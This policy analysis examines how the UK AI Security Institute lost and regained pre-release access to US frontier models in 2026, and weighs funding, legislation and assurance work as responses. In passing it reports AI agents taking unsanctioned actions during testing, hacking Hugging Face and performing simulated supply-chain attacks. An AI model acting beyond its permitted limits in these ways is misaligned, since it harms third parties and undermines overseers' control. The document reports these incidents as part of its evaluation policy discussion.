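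The White House had made a request, not an order, so the companies could in principle have refused. Politico, as cited in the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, said they could either keep models from a well-resourced tester they had worked with for years or risk annoying the Trump White House.

Anthropic had good reason to treat the White House request as more than a suggestion, because the administration had recently restricted access to two of its models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. The ban did not keep AISI out for long, since it was testing Mythos 5 by late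 July.

### Access returns

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan spoke at Imperial College London the next day. He said AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of work with the US government and the labs to "retain" access to the most powerful models before their release. The word "retain" suggests that Britain never lost that access. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried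 by NDTV Profit, instead presented the announcement as reversing an American policy.

The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google makes. AISI's access to it therefore doesn't show that either of the other two companies had resumed sharing. That access was still a privilege, because LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* notes that Google had said it would limit the model to vetted cybersecurity experts.

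OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better evidence. Its safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated 17 November. According to Diario TI, AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. AISI published its results on 1 December, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) confirms that the tests ran with cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI was therefore giving AISI early and fairly deep access about a month after the reported reversal.

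| Model | Developer and date | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, 1 September | None; unclear whether AISI received it later |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, early September | Yes, with cyber classifiers off |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, late September | AISI testing it by 12 October, while access was restricted |
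| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, 17 November | Yes, with cyber safeguards off |

### Which models, and for how long

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed. ITPro linked the White House request to the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company confirmed this. If AISI missed those models before launch, it could still have used them afterwards as an ordinary customer, but it would have lost the chance to report faults before release and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards.

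The length of the gap depends on the starting date. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, whose article proposes a new direction for AISI, put it at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. That measures how long the request was public knowledge. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic never sent AISI that model, the gap for it has not closed.

It is also unclear what Britain gave in return, if anything. Narayan credited conversations at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) refers only to "work with leading AI developers and the US Government". None of these accounts mentions terms. Britain might have promised to share its results, to test only after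 the Americans had finished, or to tighten its security. It might also have promised nothing if the American reviews had ended and the objection had lapsed.

Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last, though he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### Did anything change in Britain?

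AISI's capacity had not fallen just before its access did, which makes the loss harder to explain. The last budget cut had taken effect in April, five months before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and the technical team seems to have kept its size. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, still counted "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in October. Bloomberg, in the report that confirmed the American request, called AISI the best-funded government-backed body of its kind.

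Capacity was therefore not enough to secure access. This holds even if Mythos 5.1 was the only model AISI missed, because AISI was well funded and had a record of testing that family of models but still didn't get access.

The change of prime minister is at best a partial explanation for the gap in access. Burnham replaced Starmer in July, when AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* If labs cooperate to please a prime minister, access should weaken under one who cares less about AI, and the dates roughly fit. But AISI still seemed to have political support. Narayan had a seat at the cabinet table by 4 September, and Burnham was promoting AISI in New York in the same week that the request became public. The change of prime minister also doesn't explain why Anthropic excluded organisations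 in every other country as well.

The prospect of a British law didn't protect AISI's access either. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Byrne wrote to him about regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The exchange gave companies more reason to show that voluntary testing worked. If OpenAI and Anthropic weighed that against displeasing Washington, Washington's displeasure probably mattered more.

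### OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos

OpenAI's conduct complicates the case for American control. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, and both companies were dealing with the same AISI, British government and White House. Yet AISI tested only GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the testing, so the access was more than token.

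The request may have come too late to affect Astra. AISI must have tested the model in August or very early September, and nobody has said publicly when the White House first spoke to OpenAI. The two launches also differed. OpenAI was preparing Astra for customers in many countries, so it had a use for a foreign government's tests. Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5.1 to Americans, and sending it to AISI would have made a British government body the only foreign exception. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its experience in June gave it more reasons to be careful.

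Some of the difference may therefore have come from the companies' own choices. AISI's capacity still doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same for both companies.

The American official's claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to reconcile with Astra. The policy may set an order of testing without banning foreign tests before release. American testers could then have gone first with Astra and still left AISI time before the launch. Washington's priority would affect AISI little when a lab plans ahead, but a great deal when the lab finishes a model shortly before releasing it. Alternatively, the official may have been presenting a new demand as routine. Bloomberg called it a "change of US policy", which fits the second reading better.

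Whichever is right, the reason given was that AISI is foreign, which has nothing to do with the quality of its work. Doubling its staff and improving its tests would not have changed that.

### Could the July incident have caused it?

AISI's security failure in July is the most awkward alternative explanation, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests on its unreleased models, and the suspension may not have ended until 31 August, the day before it released Mythos 5.1. So even without pressure from Washington, AISI might have had no time to run its usual cyber tests on that model.

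AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation work, ten days before the Telegraph reported the American reversal. That timing also fits the possibility that Anthropic or the White House had been waiting for AISI to improve its security.

But the rest of the evidence suggests the incident wasn't the main cause. Anthropic's restriction covered all organisations outside the US, including those that had nothing to do with the July tests. The suspension applied to hacking tests, so it wouldn't explain why AISI couldn't examine Mythos 5.1 for biological risks. OpenAI shared Astra even though its GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved at AISI. The American official could easily have cited AISI's published incident report but gave a different reason. The incident may have made it easier for Anthropic to say no, or for Washington to ask, but it probably wasn't decisive.

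### What the quick reversal implies

AISI lost access to at least one model when the White House wanted access first, and ministers announced the return of access after the White House changed its mind. This is what would happen if the US controlled AISI's access. But the control seems to have been fairly loose, because the White House made no public order against AISI and gave way within weeks when an ally asked.

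Narayan credited the reversal to a royal gathering and diplomatic talks. AISI's expertise may also have given ministers a better case, since a government has more to lobby with when its testers find faults that American companies want to know about. Other governments had no comparable testing programme to defend, and the reports of the reversal concern Britain alone. But Britain's intelligence ties could also explain the preference for Britain, and only the officials in the talks know whether AISI's expertise persuaded anyone.

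### More money

The government's first large response was to spend more. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, it announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye reports that the money is for AISI's testing and research. The same package included £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which would use AI agents to defend computer systems, and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

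Neither report gives the period that the £120 million covers, which heavily affects how much the money is worth to AISI. If it is spread evenly over the four financial years to March 2030, it would add £30 million a year and raise the annual budget from £60 million to £90 million. If it starts in April 2027 and covers three years, the budget would reach £100 million a year. If it is all spent in one year, it would triple that year's budget but leave no new money for the next, making it a poor way to fund staff on two-year contracts.

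An extra £30 million a year would more than reverse the cut of April 2026. Doubling the technical team at the top advertised salary would use about half of the money before pensions and tax, and the rest could pay for many more long test runs and new cyber ranges.

The effect on access is much less certain. The announcement came 13 days after the reported reversal, so the new money can't have restored access unless British officials had promised the money during the talks. It also wouldn't have prevented the gap, because Washington's stated concern was the order in which governments saw the models. A larger AISI might be harder for a lab to do without, and ministers could point to its results the next time they had to lobby. These are reasons to expect some benefit, but only if the Americans care about British results.

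Tom Ough of UnHerd, whom The Week also quotes, argued that Britain could gain leverage by building on openly published models and "massively" expanding its data centres. More public computing power would not give AISI access to closed models before release. If American labs came to depend on British data centres to serve their customers, the government might gain bargaining power, but this would have little to do with AISI's competence as a tester.

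### A legal right to test

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew a different lesson in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". They listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Without the second power, AISI could have a right to examine a dangerous model but be unable to prevent its deployment.

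A law would stop labs from treating testing as a favour. It might also help a lab that wanted to cooperate, because if the White House asked it to hold back a model, the lab could reply that British law required it to share.

That would be much less effective against a binding American order like the one in June. A company with conflicting legal duties would probably obey the government that controls its headquarters, staff and exports. The committee noted that companies based in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, make most of the strongest models.

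The wording of the law would matter just as much. If Parliament required developers to submit models for testing before offering them to British customers, the duty would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A broader law could cover any model made by a company that does business in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce, and a lab could respond by launching later in Britain or withdrawing some products. The threat of legislation would be stronger if several countries adopted the same rule.

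Ministers had not committed to such a law. Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office said the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not to the AI companies. Her criticism fairly described what ministers announced that day. The government may have preferred not to commit itself while AISI's access depended on American goodwill, since a bill aimed at American companies would have risked losing it.

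### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity on 17 November, accept that AISI can no longer count on privileged access. They want it to build up work that would still be valuable if a lab or the White House cut off its access again.

Part of their proposal concerns AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and certifying the results. AISI could develop Inspect into a standard tool for private testing companies, which would lower the cost of entering the market. It could also help the government decide what to require when a power company or hospital buys AI, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. They admit that this work would go beyond AISI's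 current remit and need a political decision.

They also propose that AISI choose one or two neglected research problems. One candidate is verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built or tested a model. Another is identifying AI agents and tracing what they have done. A country that isn't an AI superpower might be well placed to develop these methods, because the US and China would each distrust a tool made by the other. The Cabinet Office had already named verification as a field Britain would support.

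The main advantage of this work is that none of it needs a lab's permission at the start. AISI can build tools and study openly published models whatever Washington decides. But open models lag behind the best closed ones, so an institute that saw only open models would learn about the most dangerous abilities several months after the labs had them. Its tools might also work less well on the newest systems, and the assurance companies that used them would have the same problem.

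Helping private companies use Inspect also takes engineers away from other work, such as preparing the next cyber range. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical experts, whom they call its most critical asset. The extra £120 million could ease the strain, depending on how quickly AISI can hire.

By the end of November, Burnham was moving partly in this direction. He said he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. AISI had also written to him about the risk that AI could begin to improve itself without human involvement. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes AISI's judgement that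 there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter had an immediate effect on the prime minister, who had shown little interest in AI four months earlier.

Standards and advice give AISI a role that Washington can't suspend by asking labs to withhold a model, but they still depend partly on what AISI learns inside the labs. Burnham seemed to recognise this when he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and asked the companies to be transparent and work with AISI. Like Sunak in 2023, he was still relying on voluntary cooperation.
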